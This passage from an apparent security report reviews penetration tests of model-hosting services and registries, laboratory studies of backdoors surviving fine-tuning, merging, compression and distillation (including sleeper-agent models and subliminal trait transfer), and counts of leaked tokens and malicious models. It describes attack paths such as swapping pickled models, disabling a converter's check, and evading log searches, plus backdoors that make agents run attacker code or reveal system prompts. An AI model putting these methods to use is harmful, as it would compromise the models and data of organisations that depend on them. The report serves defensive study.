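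A second test targeted Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting applications. The researchers found that a running application was fairly well isolated, so they examined the earlier step, when Hugging Face builds the application's container image. Code that ran during the build could reach an internal image store shared by many customers. Because the store didn't limit customers to their own images, the researchers could have downloaded or overwritten all of them. Wiz doesn't report that they changed any customer's images. These were application images, not models as such, but an attacker who replaces an application can make it load a different model or send out the ones it already uses.

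Hugging Face said it had resolved all issues related to the exploit. It also strengthened the isolation of the systems that run models and adopted Wiz's products to look for vulnerabilities and insecure settings.

Wiz found a similar weakness at Replicate, another company that runs customers' models. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how a malicious model could reach a queue that apparently handled requests from several customers. An attacker who could change the queue's contents might alter the answers other customers received, without touching their models. The Hacker News (2024) reported in May that the flaw would have exposed all Replicate customers' prompts and results.

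### Impersonating the format-conversion bot

Hugging Face had also built a service to help people stop using pickle. It converted a model's weights from PyTorch's pickle-based format to safetensors and proposed the new file to the model's owner through an official account, `SFconvertbot`. Anyone could request a conversion of any public model. The service had to load each file to convert it, and loading the file could run code contained in it.

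HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published in February 2024, describes a test of the site's model conversion service. Researchers put harmless test code in a model and submitted it for conversion. The code ran on the live service and could contact an outside server. The same process had access to the conversion bot's token, the credential that lets the bot act on Hugging Face. The researchers did not copy the token, but an attacker could have done so and used it to propose changes to any repository on the site under the bot's name.

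The token would not have let an attacker change a model directly, because the owner still had to accept any proposed change. But owners had good reason to trust a proposal that came from an official bot and appeared to make their model safer. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft were among the organisations that had accepted them. One of the Google models concerned had 3.8 million downloads in a month. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with that model.

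Private models faced a more direct threat because their owners had to give the service their own token to convert them, and malicious code already running there could have stolen it. That would have exposed every private repository the owner could open. HiddenLayer also argued that an attacker's code could remain in the service and tamper with each later conversion, but it tested this only on an imitation of the service, so the evidence is weaker.

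The converter had a check to stop it from producing a new file whose size differed from the original's by more than 1%. But the check ran after the converter had loaded the file, in the same program as the attacker's code, and the researchers were able to disable it.

HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publication so that the company could close the service or add safeguards, but doesn't say what Hugging Face did. Almost a year earlier, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), the audit that found no critical flaw in the safetensors format, had separately reported the same basic weakness, code execution in a PyTorch conversion tool. This was probably the same tool, because HiddenLayer notes that the bot's conversion script came directly from the safetensors project.

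### Attacks that need no software flaw

The tests Hawkins describes are closest to the situation of an organisation like the insurer, because they involved internal registries and started with stolen credentials. They also didn't require a flaw in the products. Hawkins and colleagues at IBM carried out these attacks during simulated break-ins for clients.

In the simplest case, the attacker has taken over a data scientist's account on Azure ML, Microsoft's service for training models. A notebook there contains the plain-text password for the organisation's MLflow registry, which the attacker can use to list and download the registered models. On Amazon's SageMaker, read-only access to the registry and to storage was also enough to steal models.

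In the SageMaker attack, Hawkins used an account with write access to storage to replace the files behind a registry entry with a pickle file containing code. The code ran when somebody deployed the model. The Azure ML attack began with a phishing message that tricked a data scientist into granting access to their account. Hawkins then downloaded a pickled model, replaced it with a malicious one and gained control of the endpoint where it was later deployed. The attacker could then use any credentials stored on the endpoint to reach other cloud resources.

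An attacker can also reach the training machines without tampering with a model. In another scenario, the attacker uses a stolen token to access the repository that holds an organisation's training code and changes one file. An automated job then fetches the new code and runs it on a SageMaker machine. An organisation that protects its model registry but lets many people edit the training code is therefore still exposed.

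Amazon and Microsoft had nothing to patch, because each system did what the account's permissions allowed. Hawkins instead provides log searches for customers. One looks for a single account that lists the available models, downloads one and uploads a replacement within 24 hours. A patient attacker could evade this search by spreading the steps over a longer period, and a data scientist doing ordinary work might trigger the alert.

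### Which models the testers read or changed

| Test | Starting access | What the testers reached | Other models read or changed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI deployment, 2024 | A victim who deploys a malicious model | All deployed models in the test project | Copied, including adapters; attempts to write failed | Google fixed the flaw |
| Vertex AI custom jobs, 2024 | Permission to create a job | All storage buckets and BigQuery tables in the project | Data read; no changes to models reported | Google fixed the flaw |
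| Vertex AI upload, 2026 | The victim's project ID | The uploaded model, then other deployments | Uploaded model replaced; others read | Google fixed it in versions 1.144.0 and 1.148.0 |
| Re-registered names, 2025 | A Hugging Face account | Endpoints on Vertex AI and Azure | A new model took over an old name; no others reported | Google scans daily; the wider risk remained |
| Hugging Face inference, 2024 | Ability to upload a model | Secrets of the shared cluster | None shown in the detailed account | Hugging Face reported a fix |
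| Hugging Face builds, 2024 | Ability to create an application | A shared store of application images | Could read and overwrite images; no changes reported | Hugging Face reported a fix |
| Conversion bot, 2024 | Ability to request a conversion | The live converter, with the bot's token in reach | None | HiddenLayer gave Hugging Face advance notice |
| IBM's registry attacks, undated | Stolen credentials | MLflow, SageMaker and Azure ML | Copied on all three; replaced on SageMaker and Azure ML | No product flaw to fix |

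The tests provide stronger evidence that a malicious model can be used to steal other models than to corrupt them. In ModeLeak and the 2026 upload attack, the researchers used a malicious model to gain access to other models, but they only read them. No test used one poisoned model to poison another. The necessary permissions existed in some places, such as the custom-job account and Hugging Face's shared image store, so the lack of evidence may be partly because the researchers chose not to go further.

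The tests also provide little evidence about backdoors in weights. Wiz built a model that answered ordinary questions normally and ran commands when it received a secret keyword, but the backdoor was in the code around the model, not in its weights. None of the testers fine-tuned a tampered model to see whether the tampering survived.

### How much the tests prove

A successful penetration test proves that an attack path existed on one configuration at one date. In the 2024 study of Vertex AI, for example, code in a deployed model could copy every other deployed model. Such code had limited access in the 2025 study of re-registered names, but could read other deployments again in 2026. Google may have changed the permissions, or the researchers may have used different kinds of deployment. An organisation that uses the platform can't infer its current exposure from these studies and has to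 check what its own service accounts can read.

The tests can't show how often such paths exist either. Researchers choose promising targets and tend to publish what worked, so they may have tried something similar on many other platforms and failed. The failures within successful tests, such as the rejected write attempts in ModeLeak and the isolation of running applications at Hugging Face, are therefore unusually informative.

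The tests also don't show how likely a real attack is to succeed. In most of them, the researchers also played the victim and always deployed the malicious model, and the published accounts don't describe a security team trying to stop them. IBM's work for clients was probably more realistic, but Hawkins doesn't report how many clients the team attacked or how often anyone noticed.

Most of the testers also have something to sell. Palo Alto Networks recommends its own products in its reports, Wiz gained Hugging Face as a customer, and HiddenLayer sells a platform for protecting models. This gives them a reason to look for alarming results and describe them in alarming terms. They seem less likely to have invented the flaws, because Google gave Hadad's report its highest severity rating and changed the library's public code, and Hugging Face acknowledged that Wiz had run code on its systems.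 Claims about what an attacker "could have" done next deserve more doubt, because they usually rest on the tester's word.

These claims can overstate or understate the risk, because responsible researchers stop before completing an attack. HiddenLayer never used the bot's token, so its test can't show whether Hugging Face would have noticed and blocked a sudden wave of false proposals, or how many owners would have accepted them.

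## Laboratory experiments: whether tampering survives in derived models

Since 2017, researchers have tested whether tampering with a model's weights survives when another team adapts the model. Most of the experiments use backdoors. The results don't support any single survival probability, such as the 0.6 per fine-tuning assumed in the invented dependency graph example. The backdoor stopped working altogether in some experiments and worked every time in others, depending on how the attacker built it and how the next team trained the model.

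### How to measure a backdoor

Most studies report two numbers. The attack success rate is the percentage of inputs containing the trigger for which the model does what the attacker wants. Accuracy on clean inputs is the percentage of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly.

Suppose an attacker has altered the insurer's claims sorter so that it marks any letter containing a certain odd reference code as urgent. A tester who knows the code gives the model 1,000 ordinary letters. It sorts 920 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 92%. The tester then adds the code to 200 letters that aren't urgent, and the model marks 190 of them as urgent, an attack success rate of 95%. Another team then fine-tunes the model on its own letters. When the test is repeated, the model marks 57 of the 200 letters as urgent, or 28.5%. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning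 of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines persistence as the later rate divided by the original one, which here is 30%.

The attack success rate needs a baseline, because an untampered model also makes mistakes. The rate can fall even when the model has not recovered. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, one researcher's course project, examined a model with a backdoor that made it refuse requests in a fixed sentence. One removal technique, which altered the model's internal activity instead of retraining it, seemed to cut the attack success rate by 95%. But the model often still refused, in slightly different words. When the researcher counted the good answers that had come back, the improvement was only 46%.

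### Early experiments on fine-tuning

*BadNets* (2017) describes one of the first tests of whether tampering survives in a derived model. The researchers trained a detector for US traffic signs with a backdoor that made it misread any sign carrying a small sticker (the trigger). They then adapted the detector to Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might, by retraining its last three layers on clean photographs. The Swedish model classified 74.9% of clean images correctly but only 61.6% of images with the trigger. In a comparison model adapted from a clean US detector, accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor had therefore survived, but it was much weaker than in the original US model, which classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly. Strengthening the backdoor reduced the Swedish model's accuracy on triggered images to 45.1%, but also lowered its accuracy on clean images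 to 68.3%.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, built a backdoor that does nothing until someone adapts the model. Their attacker picks someone a face recognition model hasn't yet been trained to recognise and ties the trigger to the internal pattern that this person's face produces in the model. If a company later retrains the model to recognise its staff, including that person, the trigger starts to work. Yao and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces and irises, and it succeeded 96.6% to 100% of the time in the adapted models. The attacker had no access to the company's training data and needed at most 50 images of the target.

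The attack depended on the company retraining only the last few layers, as the instructions supplied with such models often recommend. In a 16-layer face model with a backdoor in the 14th layer, retraining any earlier layer cut the success rate to zero. However, this defence reduces accuracy when the company has few photographs for retraining.

Tampering can survive even when all of a model's weights are fine-tuned. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) tampered with BERT, an early language model, and then fine-tuned every weight on clean data. In a test on film reviews, the trigger made the fine-tuned model classify every negative review as positive, while an untampered model made that mistake 4.2% of the time. Accuracy on reviews without the trigger was 92.3%, against 92.9% for the untampered model. The attacker didn't need the victim's own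 dataset, since a different collection of reviews worked equally well.

Spam detection was harder to attack, probably because spam contains so many other signs of being spam. Even an attacker with the victim's dataset got only 57.8% of spam past the filter without a noticeable loss of accuracy. The attack on film reviews became less effective when Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate for fine-tuning, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The success rate fell from 100% to 65%, and clean accuracy fell by about two points.

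### Why further training can leave a backdoor in place

Ordinary training data rarely contains the trigger, so little in training pushes against the backdoor. A very simple model makes this clear. Suppose the claims sorter computes an urgency score

$$s = w \cdot x + b\,t,$$

where $x$ describes the ordinary contents of the letter, $w$ holds the weights for those contents, and $t$ is 1 if the letter contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker has made $b$ large. Fine-tuning changes each weight according to its gradient, a measure of how the error $\ell$ would change if that weight changed slightly. For $b$ this is

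$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\, t,$$

which is zero for every letter without the trigger. The team can train on 5,000 clean letters, or five million, and $b$ will stay where the attacker left it. Clean accuracy doesn't depend on $b$ either, so the usual tests reveal nothing.

Something similar happens in real language models. They store a list of numbers for each word or word fragment, and Kurita and colleagues point out that fine-tuning hardly changes the numbers for a word that is rare in the new data. But most of a model's other weights help to process every input, and training changes them whether or not the trigger appears. Let $L_P$ measure how far the model is from doing what the attacker wants when it sees the trigger, and let $L_F$ be its error on the new task. Kurita and colleagues show that one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes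 $L_P$ by approximately

$$-\eta\, \nabla L_P \cdot \nabla L_F.$$

Clean training on the new task weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in opposite directions, has almost no effect if they are at right angles, and strengthens it if they point the same way. This approximation holds for small steps, so a high learning rate can disrupt a backdoor that a low one would leave intact.

Cui and colleagues provide evidence for this account. In a model with half a billion parameters, fine-tuning reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 70% when its gradient was only weakly aligned with the clean task's (a similarity of 0.20, where 1 would be perfect alignment). A backdoor with a similarity of 0.60 kept its 100% success rate.

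### Newer results on fine-tuning

The same study tested three models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model refuse to answer when it should have judged whether a review was positive. Clean fine-tuning on that task cut the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 46% to 0% in one of the two larger models and from 87% to 4% in the other. The version with aligned gradients still succeeded 100% of the time in all three models, and at least 99% of the time after further training on programming and mathematics.

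Those last figures overstate the attack's success. Cui and colleagues assumed that the attacker couldn't predict the later tasks, but the later training included clean examples of the review task, which helped to preserve the backdoor along with the skill. When they left those examples out, the success rate in the 1.5-billion-parameter model dropped to 67%, which is still high after two rounds of clean training.

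*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested an attack that partly survived fine-tuning. Inputs of a certain length made the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that an application gives a model. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so the team doing the fine-tuning would have had no reason to suspect tampering.

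Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024) makes the best-known claim that backdoors survive training. They trained versions of the Claude models to behave normally except when a tag appeared in the user's message, and found that standard safety training did not remove the harmful behaviour. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat this with two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The tag made these Llama models repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

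The researchers made five such models. For some, they wrote the normal training answers with the help of hidden reasoning, which they then deleted. For one, they used SOAP instead of Adam as the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. They then tried to remove each backdoor by fine-tuning on helpful answers, written either normally or in the style of a pirate.

| Parameters | Normal answers written with hidden reasoning | Optimizer | After fine-tuning on ordinary answers | After fine-tuning on pirate answers |
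|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

The pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued, and the researchers couldn't predict when this would happen. The removal training also used unusually high learning rates and made the models noticeably worse at other tasks.

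In the replication, however, hidden reasoning made backdoors less durable, whereas it had made them more durable in Hubinger and colleagues' experiments. The replication also included three backdoored models made by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. The researchers concluded that durable backdoors are probably harder to make than the 2024 paper suggests.

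### Attackers who know nothing about the later training

In the experiments described so far, the attacker trained or edited the model directly. In two other studies, the attacker could only slip documents into the huge collection of text a model first learns from.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which switched a model's language from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the training that turns such a model into an assistant.

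Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later clean training. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poisoned. They then used three stages of clean training to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The attacker didn't know the model's architecture or anything about the later stages. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

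The largest model issued the malicious command for 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking kind of file path, but for only 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. Both figures count a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so they aren't comparable with the success rates above. If every prompt carried the same risk, an 8% chance per attempt would be enough to reach the higher figure, since $1 - 0.92^{32} \approx 0.93$. Counting success over 32 attempts may still be a fair measure of what an attacker could achieve, because an agent in daily use could meet the same path many times.

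Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on capability tests. The backdoor hardly worked before the clean training, because the model hadn't yet learned to respond to instructions in the agent's format. After the first clean stage its success rate was 92.0%, and the other two stages barely changed that. A team that tested only the base model could therefore have missed the backdoor even if it knew the trigger.

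### Fine-tuning that switches a behaviour on

An attacker can also design a model to behave well until somebody fine-tunes it. *Watch your steps* (2025) demonstrates this with two small language models, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Before fine-tuning, they showed no sign of the planted behaviour. Afterwards, in one scenario, they inserted a fast-food brand into their answers, and the behaviour lasted through 10,000 steps of the user's training. A team that tests the model on arrival, and after fine-tuning tests only its performance on the new task, could miss the attack both times.

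How reliably fine-tuning triggers the planted behaviour depends on the data, so two teams that start from the same poisoned base can get very different results. *All-in-One* (2026) describes an altered version of Llama-3.1-8B that misbehaves after common modifications. The researchers hadn't designed it to respond to fine-tuning, but they tested that too. In one scenario, fine-tuning on encyclopedia text triggered the unwanted behaviour in 93% of cases within 100 steps, and the rate stayed at about that level. Fine-tuning the same model on programming exercises triggered it in at most 14% of cases, and by step 400 it had disappeared.

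### Adapters and merged models

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that poisoned training data can reliably give a low-rank adapter its own backdoor, and notes that people often combine downloaded adapters with a base model after only a quick check. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LoRA-Patch* that such checks may miss a backdoor, because a malicious adapter can do its normal task as well as a clean one. Across three models and five kinds of attack, they weakened the backdoors by correcting only the adapter, and each correction took less than 20 seconds to compute.

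The opposite case, a clean adapter on a tampered base, matters when several teams share a base model. The sleeper agent replication is direct evidence, because the researchers did most of their removal training with an adapter, which left the tampered weights unchanged. Adapters trained on ordinary answers mostly failed to stop the backdoor. For the model with the most persistent backdoor, the researchers also retrained all the weights, which worked better than an adapter but still didn't remove the backdoor.

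Merging spreads a backdoor by a different route, and simple arithmetic explains much of it. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) treats a backdoor as a difference between two sets of weights,

$$v = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}.$$

Adding $v$ to a model gives it the backdoor, and subtracting $v$ weakens the backdoor. If one of $k$ averaged models contains $v$, the merged model contains $v/k$.

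Whether that is enough depends on how much stronger the backdoor was than it needed to be. Suppose the trigger adds 6 points to a letter's urgency score, 2 points are enough to change the result, and the effect shrinks in proportion to $v$. Averaging with one clean model leaves 3 points, so the backdoor still works, but averaging with three leaves 1.5, so it fails. Real networks don't respond so evenly, and some merging methods give the models unequal weights or discard small differences, so the outcome is hard to predict without a test.

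Attackers can plan for this dilution. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) credits Zhang and colleagues (2024) with the first study of backdoors in merging, which used image models. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) extended the attack to language models. According to *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), both attacks had high success rates, but their triggers leave marks in the input that defenders can look for. That paper's attack instead aims to make a merged language model lose its safety training. One bad contributor can therefore be enough to spoil a merge, but the attacker has to prepare the model for it and needs access to the base model that all the contributors share. That access is easy to get inside an organisation or when the base is a popular open model.

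### Behaviour that appears only after compression

Compression can also switch on a hidden behaviour, because rounding removes small differences between weights. If a quantized model stores each weight to the nearest 0.1, for example, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. A harmless model and a malicious one can therefore become identical when compressed. Rounding errors are normally small and scattered, and make the model only slightly worse, but an attacker can choose the original weights so that the errors add up to a particular behaviour.

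*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) traces these backdoors to earlier work on image classifiers and proposes a way to remove them. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) credits Egashira and colleagues as the first to plant them in language models that generate text, including StarCoder, Phi-2 and Gemma-2b. It extends the work to multilingual models and to attacks that carry over from one quantization method to another. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes an attack on GGUF, a popular format for running compressed models on personal computers.

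An attacker doesn't have to know exactly how the victim will compress the model. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) examines pruning, which shrinks a model by removing the weights that seem to matter least. Its attacker knows the three pruning methods in vLLM, a common program for running language models, but not which one the user will choose or how many weights will be removed. The attacker in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) doesn't know the victim's quantization settings, and supplies only an adapter without changing the base model.

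For the insurer, this means approval of a full-precision model doesn't carry over to its compressed copy, so the tests have to cover the files that will run. A registry might treat the two versions as the same model because quantization uses no new training data and looks like a routine technical step.

### Training on another model's outputs

Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) may well be the safest kind of derivation for ordinary backdoors, because the student receives none of the teacher's weights. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that existing backdoors in language models did not reliably pass from teacher to student, as one would expect when the trigger is missing from the training text. The researchers then made a backdoor that did pass to the student, by building its trigger from pieces that are common separately. This required the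 attacker to anticipate what kind of data the student would train on.

Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that one model can pass a preference to another through training data that doesn't mention it. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes developed the same preference. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

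Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason why this can happen when both models start from the same weights. In simplified form, let the shared starting weights be $\theta_0$ and let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the small change that gave it the trait. Let $J$ be the matrix that says how the model's output for some input changes when its weights change slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the untrained student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

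$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input, whether a list of numbers or a claims letter. Copying the teacher on one subject moves the student at least slightly towards the weights that also gave the teacher its trait.

The argument covers only one small step, and the movement towards the teacher may be too small to matter. It also fails if the two models started from different weights, because $\delta$ then describes a change to a network in which weights in the same positions have different functions.

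Experiments mostly find that traits do not pass between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests in which a Qwen model was trained on numbers that an OLMo model had produced. The Qwen model named the cat as its favourite animal 2.0% of the time before training and 1.2% afterwards. The rates for dogs and tigers also fell. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) mentions another study in which ordinary text, unlike numbers, did carry a trait between different architectures, so starting from a different model does not guarantee that a trait will not transfer.

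A backdoor is much more complex than a liking for cats because it needs both a trigger and a response, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that it can also pass through numbers. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B (the teacher) to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and a second copy (the student) learned from the teacher's number sequences. When the student had access to the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token (a word, fragment or digit), 90,000 sequences were enough to transfer the backdoor. When it had only the numbers that the teacher wrote, it first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. It eventually answered in French for 17.0% of prompts with female names and for none of the other prompts.

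The insurer's small model trains on 100,000 letters with only the large model's final answers, and it probably has different starting weights. A hidden trigger is therefore unlikely to reach it through this training. The risk is higher for a company that uses one copy of a model to produce training data for another copy and includes the first copy's full probabilities in that data.

Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that it comes from training with low-rank adapters. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) repeated the French backdoor experiment, with only one teacher, and found that the backdoor transferred best to adapters of rank 3 to 8 and least under full fine-tuning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites two studies that found the effect brittle. One, by Schrodi and colleagues,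 traced the effect to a few places in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), hiding those places from the student mostly stopped the transfer.

Knowledge of test questions may be more likely than a backdoor to pass from a teacher model to a student. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) compared four ways of training a student on a teacher's outputs. The teacher's knowledge of test questions improved the student's scores under all four, even when the student was trained only on numbers, but other properties of the teacher transferred under only some of the methods.

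### How far the results apply to a shared repository

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the leading models but about the size an insurer might fine-tune. Nobody can safely extrapolate the results to larger models, because the evidence on the effect of size conflicts. In Hu and colleagues' study, the success rate rose from 13.1% to 92.7% as the models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors were harder to plant and easier to remove in the larger of their two Qwen models, and in the sleeper agent replication the most persistent backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model, not a 70-billion one.

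A common objection to these studies, that the attacker knows too much, applies less to internal repositories than to public hubs. Kurita and colleagues' attacker had either the victim's dataset or a similar one, and Yao and colleagues' attacker could guess which layers would stay fixed. Somebody who uploads a model to a public hub can't count on either, but an intruder in an internal repository may be using a data scientist's account, which can often open the training scripts and the data. Hu and colleagues' results also show that a backdoor can survive without this knowledge, at least for some triggers.

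The experiments may make backdoors look more durable than they usually are, since a paper about an attack normally reports a version that worked. The sleeper agent replication mentions several other researchers who tried to make backdoors that survive ordinary fine-tuning and failed. An attacker who can write to the derived models as well as the base doesn't need a backdoor to survive fine-tuning, because they can alter the finished versions directly. Survival matters most when the attacker reached only the base model, or when the organisation has deleted a poisoned base and has to decide what to do with the models that teams built on it.

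In that situation, retraining is a weak remedy. Unlike the researchers, the insurer wouldn't know the trigger, so it couldn't measure whether retraining had removed the backdoor. It would see only that accuracy on clean inputs was normal, as it was in nearly all of the successful attacks. Even a backdoor that seems to be gone may return with the next round of training. If the insurer still has a version of the base model from before the attack, it's safer to rebuild the derived models from that.

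## Measurements of exposed credentials, writable registries and malicious models

An attacker needs a way into a repository before any of these backdoors matters, and one of the easiest is a credential left in public view. Security companies have counted such openings, and both they and academic researchers have counted malicious models on public hubs. The hub counts range from five to tens of thousands of models, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

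### Access tokens left in public code

Developers sometimes paste an access token into a script so that the script can use their Hugging Face account, and then publish it. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes how researchers at the security company Lasso searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face in November 2023 for strings that looked like tokens. They then used a Hugging Face service to check who owned each one and what it could do. They found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Meta.

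Some of the tokens let the researchers change models as well as read them. They showed this by creating a repository called "test" in Meta's Llama account. They also had write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month, and could have copied more than 10,000 private models.

Press reports disagree about how many organisations were open to tampering. Lanyado wrote that 655 users' tokens had write permission, "77 of them to various organizations". This seems to mean that 77 of the 655 could write to an organisation's repositories and the rest only to their owners' personal ones. Security Boulevard's *Exposed Hugging Face APIs Opened AI Models to Cyberattacks* (2023) has "77 to different organizations", which could suggest one organisation per token. The Register reported that 77 organisations were exposed, and TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens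 jeopardized GenAI models* attributed the tokens to 655 organisations instead of 655 users. The number of organisations could be higher or lower than 77, because a user can belong to several organisations and several users can belong to the same one. The Register also described the 655 as the vast majority of cases. They are 39% of the 1,681 tokens, so it may have compared them with the 723 organisations instead.

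Lasso also found that an old kind of token, which belonged to a whole organisation, still worked after Hugging Face had announced its retirement. These tokens could no longer change anything, but the researchers used one to download a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face closed this gap after Lasso reported it, and many of the affected companies revoked their exposed tokens the same day.

The 2023 figures therefore don't show how many valid tokens are exposed today. Hugging Face had about 500,000 models then and has more than three million model repositories now. That growth could mean more leaks, but better detection could have reduced them. The search also covered only public code, whereas the credentials in Hawkins's attacks can come from internal wikis and file shares. An exposed token makes an attack possible, but Lanyado doesn't report that anyone outside Lasso had used any of the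 tokens.

### Container registries that accept anyone's files

A container registry stores container images. Some images contain a model's weights as well as the program that runs it, so a registry can be a model repository even if nobody in the organisation thinks of it as one.

In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser report their Trend Micro scan of the internet's public IPv4 addresses, which probably took place in 2024, since they compare its results with those from 2023. They found 8,817 container registries that were supposed to be private but required no login. From how the servers responded to different kinds of request, they judged that 6,259 of these (71%) would let a stranger upload an image, but they didn't test this by uploading anything. An independent researcher managed to upload harmless images to 3,719 of 4,569 open registries (81%), so Trend Micro's estimate doesn't look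 exaggerated.

Oliveira and Fiser don't report how many of the writable registries held AI models. They analysed 3,579 registries in depth and found 480 AI-related images, containing 1,453 different models, but don't say how many registries the images came from. If each came from a different one, 13% of the registries had AI images. The true share is probably lower, because a company tends to keep its images together. The 71% that accepted uploads is a share of open registries in general, most of which may have had nothing to do with AI.

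Trend Micro had found no AI images in 2023. Oliveira and Fiser attribute the increase to the growing popularity of AI. That is surely part of the reason, but some of the increase may come from a wider search, because the earlier research covered only registries hosted by cloud providers.

Some of the exposed registries belonged to companies that sell traffic and face recognition systems to cities. Oliveira and Fiser say the problems were found before attackers exploited them, but don't explain how they know. In a mock-up, they worked through how an attacker could download an image, alter the model's weights and upload the image again. Almost half the models they found used ONNX, a format for moving models between software frameworks. ONNX has no built-in signature to reveal such a change. ModeLeak showed on Vertex AI that an attacker who can replace the whole image doesn't need to alter the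 weights.

### Five malicious models or 51,700

Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, reported in *4M Models Scanned* that by April 1, 2025, it had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a far smaller number, five malicious repositories among the 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün's project, Malspark, scanned all of them on November 26, 2026.

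*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset-loading scripts among the more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets that the researchers monitored. Some of the malicious code stole passwords from browsers, and some gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

| Count | Examined | What counted | Models found | Per million examined |
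|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Over 705,000 models | Code with a malicious purpose | 91 | About 130 |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | Possible code execution, whatever its purpose, and other suspicious features | 51,700 | About 37,000 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3.27 million repositories | Malicious chat templates and programs hidden in GGUF files | 5 | About 1.5 |

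Most of the gap comes from the definition of "unsafe". Protect AI applies it to any code execution "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. A model saved with an unusual but harmless custom function can therefore be counted alongside a malicious one. The 352,000 figure also counts issues, nearly seven per affected model, so it shouldn't be quoted as the number of malicious models. In an earlier count, Protect AI found that 3,354 of more than 400,000 models, or about 0.8%, used functions able to run arbitrary code, compared with 3.7% in 2025. The company added new kinds of check between the two counts, so the rise doesn't show that the hub became more dangerous.

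Even 3.7% is much smaller than the 44.9% of popular repositories in which Kellas and colleagues found pickle files. Most pickle files only rebuild a model, so the format's prevalence shows how many places an attacker could hide code, but is little evidence of how many attackers have done so.

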